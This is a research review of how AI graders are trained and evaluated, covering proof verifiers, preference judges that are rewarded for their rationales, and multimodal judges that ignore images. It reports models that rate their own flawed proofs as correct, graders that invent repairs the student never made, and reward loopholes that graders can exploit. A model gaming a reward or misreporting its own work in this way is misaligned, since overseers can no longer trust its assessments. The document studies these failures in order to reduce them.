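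Their procedure for labelling new proofs partly compensates for a grader that reports too little. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a problem. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof receives that score. If no analysis reports a legitimate problem, it receives 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. One cautious analysis does little damage, because others may report the error it left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but again give no figure.

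They then trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's score as its reward. When they asked this model to assess its own proof as well, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

The self-assessment reward is the product of R_score and R_meta for the model's analysis of its own proof, and a response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the model writes a fatally flawed proof, it earns 0 for calling the proof perfect and 0.24 for describing the flaw correctly. If the flaw is minor, it earns 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 for calling the proof perfect and 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 for reporting the flaw. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1, so fixing an error always earns more than reporting it.

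The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grader. Achieving them took a great deal of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. The results show that the grader's feedback was good enough to train a strong proof writer. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare the system with one trained without meta-verification, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

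### Comparing reported errors with expert annotations

Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier has no list of the real errors, so it can't detect the ones a grader misses. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplied such a list in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. Mathematicians annotated 888 proofs that language models had written for university and doctoral-level problems. They marked and explained the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, such as notation slips.

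One of these proofs is for the theorem that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this omission as a fatal error in step 9, and a confused sign convention in step 5 as a recoverable error.

The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, must treat the experts' annotations as correct and not regrade the proof. It accepts a reported error only if the grader points to a step that the experts marked, gives essentially the same reason, and makes a claim that the proof's text supports. The task is mostly comparing texts, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

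It then assigns each grading to one of four levels. For the circle proof, a grader that finds both errors and invents none earns 1. One that notices the existence proof is missing but overlooks the sign convention earns 0.75. A grader that rejects the proof without finding the fatal error earns 0.5, and one that passes the proof earns 0.

Under Kong and colleagues' reward, a grader that rejects a proof for an invented reason therefore still earns 0.5, whereas it would earn nothing under Shao and colleagues' reward. A grader that lists no errors earns less, because an empty list counts as passing the proof, so Kong and colleagues' reward is stricter about omitted errors than Shao and colleagues' is.

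Even so, it discourages blind rejection more than an outcome reward would. Suppose a grader thinks a proof is flawed with probability f but can't find the flaw. If only the verdict counts, rejecting the proof has the higher expected reward when f exceeds one half. If a correct but unsupported rejection earns 0.5, then rejecting earns f/2 on average and accepting earns 1 − f, so rejecting is better only when f exceeds two thirds.

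However, the reward may teach graders to look for trivial faults. Its instructions treat a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors, not even recoverable ones, so a grader that passes a good proof with one notation slip gets no reward.

### What the annotations revealed

Kong and colleagues first tested eleven existing models as graders. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting correctly rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score on those proofs fell to 55.1 once its reasons counted. If the score is an average over the four levels, as the scoring rule implies, GPT-5.5 earned an average of about 0.75 per correct rejection, which is the mark for finding the fatal error but missing or adding something minor. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the flawed proofs but averaged about 0.92 per correct rejection, so it explained the flaws it found better.

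The researchers then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, with two different rewards and tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
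| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding the reasons improved the verdicts, which Shao and colleagues had found unchanged. But the improvement on the flawed proofs was only 4.8 percentage points, which is fewer than five proofs, since the whole test set has 94. The comparison also counts only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons got better.

A penalty for bad reasons appears to help, but changes to the training data had a larger effect. When the researchers added more difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the grader became too strict and accepted only 56.8% of sound proofs. They corrected this by adding about 1,200 sound proofs, which models had repaired using the experts' suggestions, and the balanced score rose to 79.1. Requiring eight separate gradings to agree before accepting a proof raised the score to 82.1.

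A model can also be both too harsh and too generous. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, 88% of which had faulty reasoning or an incomplete or badly structured argument. A grader can pass such a proof by overlooking the flaw or by repairing it, and these counts don't distinguish the two.

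### Repairs that the student never made

Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier does little to penalise a grader that fills gaps. It is instructed to check whether the proof contains the steps that the grader describes, but also to exclude any praise of the proof from its rating, even if the praise is justified. It would give the top rating to the grader that passes the odd-number proof because the student "clearly meant two different letters". Only the score term could penalise that grader, which would still get half the reward if the expert considered the slip minor.

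*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* gives detailed examples of such repairs. It uses 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions, made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded each solution from 0 to 7 and settled their disagreements together.

The experts gave one geometry solution 2 points. Given only the problem and the student's solution, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 gradings. Its feedback was that the student had asserted several key claims without proof and that others were false. When the researchers added the reference solution and the marking scheme, Kimi gave the same solution 7 points every time. The marking scheme had an entry for proving that a certain point was the centre of a circle, and Kimi now credited the student with that proof, although it had previously rejected the steps leading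 to it. The grader seems to have mistaken the description of a correct solution for a description of the student's work.

The researchers chose this case because the gap was unusually large, but the pattern was not limited to it. Three of the smaller or weaker graders agreed less with the experts when given the reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so mistaking a 0 for a 6 counts 36 times as much as mistaking it for a 1. Kimi's weighted kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.28.

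*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found the opposite for proofs that models had written from scratch. Without aids, its six graders overestimated the grade by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average, and providing a reference solution and marking scheme reduced the error for all six. The difference may be due to how the flawed proofs were produced. A solution made by planting errors in the reference keeps most of the reference's structure and vocabulary, so a grader that compares the two will find that they mostly match. But the two studies also used different graders, so this explanation is uncertain.

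### Making the grader defend every grade

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* proposes *MABGrader*, a method meant to stop a grader from settling on a generous grade and then justifying it. The method first prompts a language model eight times, once for each grade from 0 to 7, to assume that the grade is right and justify it. This produces arguments for grades the model would never have chosen, including low ones.

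The same model, now instructed to act as a judge, rates how fair each justification is from 1 to 5. The method converts this rating into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers call this number a reward, but they use it only to choose the grade and do no training.

A judge's ratings can vary from one attempt to the next, so the method has to decide which justifications to rate again. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each grade is one machine. After rating every justification once, the method repeatedly chooses the grade with the largest value of

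average reward + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the judge has already rated that grade, and c controls how much the method explores. The square root is large for grades that the judge has rarely rated, so a grade with one mediocre rating may get another chance.

The researchers set c to 0.25 and allowed 16 ratings in total. In round 9, each grade has one rating and the same exploration term, about 0.52, so the method returns to the grade with the best rating. If that grade keeps receiving 5 out of 5, its exploration term shrinks with each new rating. A grade that received 4 is rated again in round 12, but one that received 3 is not rated again within the 16 ratings.

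### How much it helped

The researchers mainly compare against the grading prompt of ProofGrader, the grader developed in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They ran this prompt 16 times per solution and took the most frequent grade. All the graders had the reference solution and marking scheme. The table gives each grader's weighted kappa with the experts' grades.

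| Model | ProofGrader, majority of 16 | MABGrader | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 39% |

The main result, a 26.4% gain in weighted kappa, matches the average of the last column. Three models improved substantially, but the strongest did not improve. All four remain below 0.76, the agreement between the two human experts. The test set has only 48 solutions, and the researchers chose c by trying five values on those same solutions, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

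The bandit rule seems to contribute little to accuracy. With Qwen3.5-27B, a simpler version that rated every justification five times reached a weighted kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full method. Most of the improvement must therefore come from writing and judging a separate justification for each grade. The rule does reduce the number of ratings needed from 40 to 16.

Majority voting can't achieve the same effect because the errors are too consistent. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 ordinary gradings agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 solutions, and their majority was 1.38 points too high on average. MABGrader reduced this to 0.34 points.

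### The missing correction

One solution shows how the method can expose an invented repair. The problem is about sharing a ring of cupcakes among several people. The student needed a graph connecting people to groups of cupcakes but connected them to individual cupcakes instead, which made the rest of the argument meaningless. The experts gave the solution 0.

In its ordinary gradings, Gemini 3 Pro identified the wrong definition and deducted points for it, but gave full marks for the later steps on the grounds that the student had treated the cupcakes correctly from there on. Its majority grade was 6. Under MABGrader, justifying a 6 required claiming that the student had implicitly corrected the definition partway through, but the text contains no such correction. Justifying a 0 only required pointing out that a valid theorem proves nothing about a wrongly defined graph. Under the judging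 prompt, the justification for 0 received the full reward and those for the high grades received very little, so the method chose 0.

Another case is less convincing. A student had made an off-by-one error in a formula, and the experts gave the solution 5. In the justification for a 7, the error was a transcription slip, while in the justification for a 5 it was a critical algebraic error that left a gap in the proof. The judge gave both the full reward, so it hadn't recognised which reading was right. The method then chose 5 through a tie-break. According to the case study, it resolves ties in favour of the lower grade, but according to the paper's description of the algorithm, it breaks them at random.

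A rule that favours low grades can correct a generous grader, but it will also mark down students whose mistakes are only slips. MABGrader's grades were on average 0.98 points too low with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.60 too low with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Qwen, majority voting using the ProofGrader prompt had given grades that were 1.89 points too high.

The judging prompt that the researchers call an "oracle" uses the same model under different instructions, with the same reference solution and marking scheme. It has no trusted information about the student's proof. An oracle baseline would need something like the experts' annotations, which Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier. If a model tends to read a correction into a proof when grading, it may also accept that correction when judging its own justification. In the cupcake case it didn't, presumably because the justification for a 6 had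 to state the correction openly, so the judge could check it against the text. Requiring every justification to quote the line where the student makes the correction would make that check easier, because the justification for a 6 would have had no line to quote.

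## Preference judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A preference grader reads a request and two responses, names the better response and gives its reasons. Developers use its choices to train chat models on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice or writing letters. The grader learns from labels recording which response human annotators preferred. Some annotators also wrote down their reasons, and two research teams at Alibaba have built these into the grader's reward. Their graders then chose better, and the models trained with them also improved. But this reward measures whether the grader's reasons agree with the annotators', not whether the two responses support them.

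### How often the reasons fail to match

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what caused the French Revolution. Response A lists several causes, including economic crisis and social inequality. Response B mainly blames a weak king. The grader correctly prefers A, but only for its structure, and says that both responses are factually correct. The human critic says that B gets the history wrong.

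To count such cases, the researchers used comparisons from HelpSteer3, as Lai and colleagues did. They checked each verdict against the human label and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each grader's critique with the human one. The third column of the table gives their main result as a share of the grader's *correct verdicts*. The last column is approximate because it multiplies that share by the accuracy the same paper reports on HelpSteer3.

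| Grader | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Correct verdict but flawed critique, per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7B), trained as a grader | 65.0% | 44.24% | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 21 |

The share of flawed critiques across all of RM-R1's verdicts was higher than 44.24%, because wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques too.

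"Flawed" here means that the critique did not match the human one closely enough, and the percentages depend heavily on which model does the matching. The researchers tested their method on only 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the graders under test, classified 45 of them correctly. Lai and colleagues, who used a different reference and matching model, found that only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a failed rationale. Gemini 3 Pro, which had prepared the reference rationales and done the matching, had the lowest rate in their study, at 5.6%.

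### Why two options make guessing worse

Zongqi Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics problems and found that correct answers very rarely came from invalid reasoning. But a preference grader, like a pass-or-fail grader, has only two options, so luck can account for many of its correct verdicts.

Guessing alone could produce flawed critiques at roughly the rates reported. Suppose a grader understands 64 of 100 comparisons and guesses the other 36. It will get about 18 of the guesses right, so 18 of its 82 correct verdicts (22%) will be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same accuracy, and 26% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques. A grader with RM-R1's accuracy of 65% would understand 30 comparisons and guess 70, so 35 of its 65 correct verdicts (54%) would be luck. RM-R1's measured rate of flawed critiques was 44%. These graders weren't necessarily guessing, since a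 habit such as preferring the longer response could produce the same pattern.

Researchers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer. This isn't possible for a preference grader, whose task is to choose between two responses, so any further information has to come from the critique.

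### A bonus for matching the human critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues give the grader −1 for a response in the wrong format and 0 for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict, the reward is

R = 1 + λ × M,

where M is 1 if the critique matches the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A correct verdict with a poor critique still earns 1, but because training compares gradings within a group, the bonus for the others works like a penalty on it.

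To decide M, GPT-5-mini lists the key arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to settle the choice on their own. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response. The model then computes

F1 = 2 × matches / (human arguments + grader's arguments),

and M is 1 if F1 is above 0.5. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error counts as the only human argument. A grader that finds it and adds one other key argument scores 2/3 and gets the bonus. If it adds two, it scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus, even if both additions are sound.

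Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons came with human critiques. For the others, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, which has the same architecture as the grader but outputs a number instead of text. It reads the request, the two responses and the grader's critique, and predicts the reward the critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. Its prediction sets only the bonus, so a wrong verdict still earns 0. MetaRM learns what matching critiques tend to look like and, unlike the meta-verifiers for proofs, is not instructed to check whether a reported problem exists.

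A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the grader's critiques change during training, so the researchers kept updating it on the comparisons that had human critiques. In a smaller experiment, a 7B grader averaged 53.5% accuracy over seven benchmarks when it received only an outcome reward on comparisons without human critiques, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated one. The corresponding figures for an 8B grader were 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6%.

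### Splitting human reasons into separate points

A single yes-or-no match discards most of what the annotators wrote. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and colleagues keep more of it by having GPT-5 split the comments into separate points and remove vague remarks and duplicates. The resulting test set has 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with three to seven points each.

The grader lists its reasons from most to least important and then gives its verdict. Another model matches each human point with at most one of the grader's reasons, using each reason only once so that a single broad reason can't earn credit for several points. It scores each match from 0 to 1. *Rationale consistency* is the total match score divided by the number of human points, averaged over all comparisons.

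In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the annotators' points, giving it a score of 75%, but none of o3-mini's did. o3-mini credited B with stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. Across the whole test set, the best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

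### The average-precision reward

For training, Binghai Wang and colleagues use average precision, a measure from the study of search engines that also takes order into account:

AP = (sum of P@k over every rank k that holds a matched reason) / (number of human points).

P@k is the share of the grader's first k reasons that match a point made by a human. The final reward is the average precision (AP) multiplied by the outcome reward, much as the proof-grading reward of Shao and colleagues multiplies its terms.

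Suppose a user asks for a party invitation of at most 50 words for Saturday. The annotators prefer response B because A runs to 80 words, gives the day as Sunday and leaves out the address. The grader also prefers B and gives four reasons:

1. A is too long.
2. B has a warmer tone.
3. A gives the wrong day.
4. B has a neater layout.

The first and third reasons match human points. P@1 is 1/1 and P@3 is 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. The table shows the reward if the same four reasons come in a different order or lead to the wrong verdict.

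| Ranks of the two matched reasons | Verdict | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Correct | (1 + 1)/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | Correct | (1 + 2/3)/3 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 4 | Correct | (1/3 + 2/4)/3 | 0.28 |
| 1 and 2 | Wrong | 0.67 × 0 | 0 |

An outcome reward would give 1 in each of the first three rows. The grader can't earn more than 0.67 here because it never mentions the missing address. Unmatched reasons lower the reward only if a matched one comes after them, and the grader may list any number of reasons during training, so it can add doubtful ones at the end of its list without risk.

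Under Zongqi Wang and colleagues' reward, if all these reasons counted as key arguments, F1 would be 4/7, or 0.57, and the grader would get the full bonus whatever order the reasons were in. The two rewards differ most when the verdict is correct but none of the reasons match. Wang and colleagues' reward is then 1, while the average-precision reward is 0, the same as it gives a wrong verdict.

### Effects on verdicts and on the models trained

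Binghai Wang and colleagues trained two models with the average-precision reward and with an outcome reward, changing nothing else in the training. They tested the graders on RM-Bench, which measures whether a grader notices subtle differences without being misled by style, and on JudgeBench, which has hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Outcome reward only | With the rationale reward |
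|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on outcomes alone made the judges' reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 started at 0.25, fell to 0.21 with the outcome reward and rose to 0.37 with the rationale reward. On creative writing, a new domain where other annotators had supplied the reasons, the figures were 0.24, 0.17 and 0.25, so the rationale reward mostly prevented a decline there.

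Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of their two models. They compared an outcome reward with a stricter one that gives 1 only if both the verdict and the rationale pass. For their 14B grader, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed was 40.0% before training, 46.9% after outcome training and 29.2% with the stricter reward. For the 8B grader, outcome training made little difference (45.8% before and 44.6% after), and the stricter reward reduced the share to 34.6%.

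The critique bonus improved Zongqi Wang and colleagues' 7B grader by less than their paper reports. The paper gives the grader's average over seven benchmarks as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%. The average without the bonus was 61.6%, so the bonus added 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

Both teams found that they needed the outcome reward. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues let wrong verdicts earn the critique bonus too, the average fell to 62.8%.

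Two groups have tested whether such a grader trains better models. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained one chat model with their grader and another with an outcome-only grader, then compared the two models' answers on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. Averaged over four language models acting as judges, the model trained with their grader won 52.3% of comparisons and the other won 39.4%. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to 5–6 points with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. On the same benchmark, Binghai Wang and colleagues report that scores rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative-writing requests and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts, though the confidence intervals for the hard prompts overlap.

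HumanEval+ checks code by running tests, so its results don't depend on a language model's opinion. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had each grader pick the best of eight programs. Programs chosen by the grader trained with the critique bonus passed 86.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the outcome-only grader. The model that wrote the programs scored 77.1% without selection, so the outcome-only grader's choices slightly lowered the pass rate.

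Lai and colleagues also tested how well a grader's accuracy predicts its value for training. They trained the same 8B model separately with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the two graders with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3. The measured reward rose in both cases. Performance on other benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, whose rationales had failed more often. The two graders also differ in size and training, so their rationales may not be the only cause.

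### Human reasons as an oracle

These rewards rely on the annotators' reasons to establish what matters in a comparison, but annotators overlook things. Suppose the grader's second reason in the invitation example is that A misspells the host's name, a real error that no annotator mentioned. The reward stays at 0.56, the same as for the remark about tone. If the grader leaves this reason out, the reason about the wrong day moves up to second place and the reward rises to 0.67, so the grader loses 0.11 for reporting the misspelling. If an annotator miscounts the words in A, a grader is rewarded for repeating the mistake but not for counting correctly.

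A case in Binghai Wang and colleagues' appendix shows how this can happen. A user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one response suggested that the user meant Geoffrey Howe. An annotator remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this remark when it prepared the human points because it judged that the remark didn't criticise either response. When GPT-5 later graded the same pair, the second of its four reasons was that the response had turned to Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. No human point matched that reason. The other three reasons matched all three human points, so GPT-5 scored 100% for rationale consistency. Under the average-precision reward, the same list would score (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81, and without the reason about Hurd it would score 1.

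When GPT-5 prepares the human points, it is also instructed to keep only those about problems, so accurate praise from the grader has nothing to match. Praise for one response without any comparison made up 17.8% of the grader's reasons before training, 62.0% after outcome training and 0.05% with the rationale reward. Binghai Wang and colleagues see the drop as a return to genuine comparison, but part of it may have happened because the grader learned that praise is never rewarded.

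A reason can match what annotators wrote without having any support in the text. The training prompt asks the grader to predict which response human experts will favour, so a grader that knows annotators' habits well could guess their reasons. A reason can also be true of the text without matching what annotators wrote. o3-mini's remark that response B described its advertisements as under 100 characters was true but irrelevant, like the remark about the bulleted list in Lai and colleagues' example, and it earned no credit.

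There is still a practical argument for human reasons, because models are poor at checking critiques without them. In the test on 49 labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 correctly when comparing them with human critiques but only 36 when judging them directly. GPT-4o-mini classified 36 correctly with the human critiques and 13 without, which is worse than chance. The samples the researchers labelled included the human critiques, which may have biased the labels towards the comparison method.

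Guiquan Sun, Bing Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid human reasons by breaking the check into smaller parts. Their method, DeCert, splits a rationale into single claims and scores it on three things:

- *Soundness* is whether the cited evidence supports each claim and each inference follows from earlier claims.
- *Coverage* is whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter for the comparison.
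- *Decision support* is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale with no coverage scores 0 even if it is sound. Sun and colleagues use the overall scores to pick better and worse gradings of the same comparison, always ranking a correct verdict above a wrong one, and train the grader to prefer the better grading. A Qwen3-8B grader trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% after outcome-only training on the same data. On JudgeBench, the grader had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders.

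Under DeCert, the claim that the name is misspelt would count as sound even if no annotator had noticed the error. It would count towards coverage only if the error appeared on a list of important issues, which a language model draws up from the request and the two responses. DeCert therefore still relies on an oracle to decide which issues matter, but not to decide whether a claim is true of the text.

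Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the human critiques but use them differently. They train a model to write a list of key points for each comparison and then to mark each point as matched, missing or misstated in the grader's critique. The score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and misstated points. If a critique matches two of three points, it scores 0.80 if it omits the third and 0.67 if it gets the third wrong. Reasons outside the list don't enter the formula. The grader can therefore report the misspelt name at no cost, but it can also invent a misspelling at no cost.

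Li and colleagues report better results than either of the Alibaba teams' rewards gave on the same base models. The difference partly reflects the amount of data, because the average-precision reward needs human critiques and only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons had them.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses graders that pick a winner and then declare it better on every criterion. A separate model, fixed during training, receives the two responses and one criterion at a time, then picks the better response on that criterion or calls a tie. The grader earns reward when its verdicts on the criteria match the fixed model's. In the invitation example, a grader that prefers B would lose reward for calling it better on tone if the fixed model finds A warmer. This method needs no human critiques, but the fixed model learned from another language model's evaluations,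 so that model's mistakes replace those of human annotators.

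## Judges of images that do not look

A grader marking answers about a picture can ignore the picture, even though it is part of the evidence, and judge the text alone. Ordinary accuracy scores barely change when this happens, because the answer that reads better usually also fits the picture. Several teams have designed training rewards to make graders use the picture. Checking whether a grader does so has proved harder than it seemed, which affects how fairly it can be penalised for not looking.

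### Choosing the fuller answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. Answer A says the name isn't visible. Answer B gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench, which it isn't. Human annotators preferred A, but the grader chose B. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name.

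To measure how much graders rely on pictures, the researchers compared each grader's accuracy with a blind baseline, in which the grader saw the question and both answers but no picture. On VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 61.1% of the time with the picture and 57.9% without it. Seeing the picture improved accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points among the six models. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, another benchmark, no model gained more than 2.9 points, and two did slightly better without the picture.

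Zou and colleagues attribute this to a preference for informative answers. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. Humans preferred that answer in about 68% of comparisons on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. As a grader, GPT-4o agreed with humans in 85.3% of those comparisons, but in only 26.3% of the ones where humans preferred the less informative answer. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score about 68%, slightly more than the best of the eight graders they tested. Length explains only part of the preference. When they kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracies fell from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points.

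A small gain in accuracy from seeing the picture doesn't prove that a grader ignores it. The picture might correct many verdicts and spoil as many others, leaving the average unchanged. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, counted changed verdicts in a different grading task. Four commercial graders changed 77% of their verdicts when a blank image replaced the picture, but only 57% when an unrelated picture did.

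Zou and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The grader first corrects both answers to fit the picture, merges them into one text and then compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8%, but it requires a second pass through the model. Where the more informative answer was the wrong one, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A simpler version, in which the grader wrote its own answer and used that as the reference, lowered overall accuracy to 65.1% because the grader rejected correct details that its own answer didn't mention.

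### Observations before claims

*MJ1*, a grader trained by Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, has to look at the pictures before it does anything else. Earlier research had found that models pay less attention to a picture as their response gets longer, and a grader's scores come at the very end. *MJ1* therefore works in a fixed order:

1. It describes the pictures in the request and in both responses.
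2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
3. It checks each claim against its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on criteria for the task.
5. It scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The training reward adds three terms:

R = R_format + R_correct + R_consistency

R_format gives up to 0.2 for the right layout. R_correct is 1 if the higher score goes to the response that humans preferred. To set R_consistency, a program swaps the two responses in the prompt and swaps the labels A and B throughout the grader's descriptions, claims and checks. The program then deletes the comparison and the scores, and the grader writes them again. R_consistency is 1 if the preference moves to the other label and 0 if it stays on the same label. If the program can't read any scores, the whole reward is 0.

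A verdict that is both correct and consistent under the swap earns 2.2, and one that is only correct or only consistent earns 1.2. Kumar and colleagues introduced the consistency term because the model had been choosing response A about twice as often as B, although the labels were balanced. With the term, the model chose the two nearly equally often.

It is less clear whether the term also makes the grader look at the images. The term rewards a verdict that follows from the grader's descriptions, even if the grader made them up. The program reuses those descriptions after the swap, so a grader could follow its invented details to the same response and earn the full point. Kumar and colleagues call this possibility "consistency theater". They think it would be difficult for a model that has to commit to its observations first, but they don't rule it out.

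To support their design, they gave an untrained model the right pictures, pictures from other items or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the right pictures and lowest with the wrong ones. Accuracy fell close to chance with both the wrong pictures and the blank square, which looks very different from the results of Zou and colleagues. This is probably because half the tasks were about image editing, where the responses are pictures. A grader that can't see them has almost nothing to judge, so the test is little guide to graders of written answers, which can still use the text.

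Kumar and colleagues also tried the five-step prompt without training, on 500 image-editing comparisons and 500 visual-reasoning comparisons. Compared with open-ended reasoning, it raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the second gain could easily be chance.

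*MJ1* trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, first on example gradings and then with the reward, using data from 38,000 image edits, 12,000 images generated from text and 20,000 reasoning questions. The model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. It beat Gemini on generated and edited images but trailed on visual reasoning, at 76.4% against 79.5%. The paper gives no accuracy for a version trained without the consistency term, so training on this many labelled comparisons may account for much of the improvement.

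### Answers that contradict the picture

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency reward adds nothing to visual grounding on items that can be judged from the text alone. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, created items that require the image. They took correct responses from an existing preference dataset and had a language model change a visual detail in each, such as a colour, an object count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. They also made a second version of each response with both a visual error and faulty reasoning.

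Suppose a picture shows three red apples and two green ones, and the question asks how many there are. The grader has to rank these responses:

- **Correct:** three red and two green make five.
- **Visual error:** four red and two green make six.
- **Visual and reasoning errors:** four red and two green make nine.

Only the picture reveals what is wrong with the second response. The third fails on arithmetic, so a grader can reject it without looking.

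The reward is the share of the three pairs that the grader puts in the right order. It is 1 if the whole order is right, 2/3 if one pair is misplaced, 1/3 if two are, and 0 if the order is reversed. A response in the wrong format also gets 0.

A grader that never looks at the picture can still do well under this reward. It puts the faulty arithmetic last and guesses the order of the other two, which earns either 1 or 2/3 with equal probability, or 0.83 on average. Looking at the picture adds only 0.17. Park and colleagues train with a form of GRPO that partly makes up for this by scaling rewards by their spread within the group, so even a small difference can produce a strong training signal. The altered responses may also differ from the originals in wording, so a grader could learn to recognise the edits instead of checking the picture. Grading the same triplets with the picture withheld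 would reveal this.

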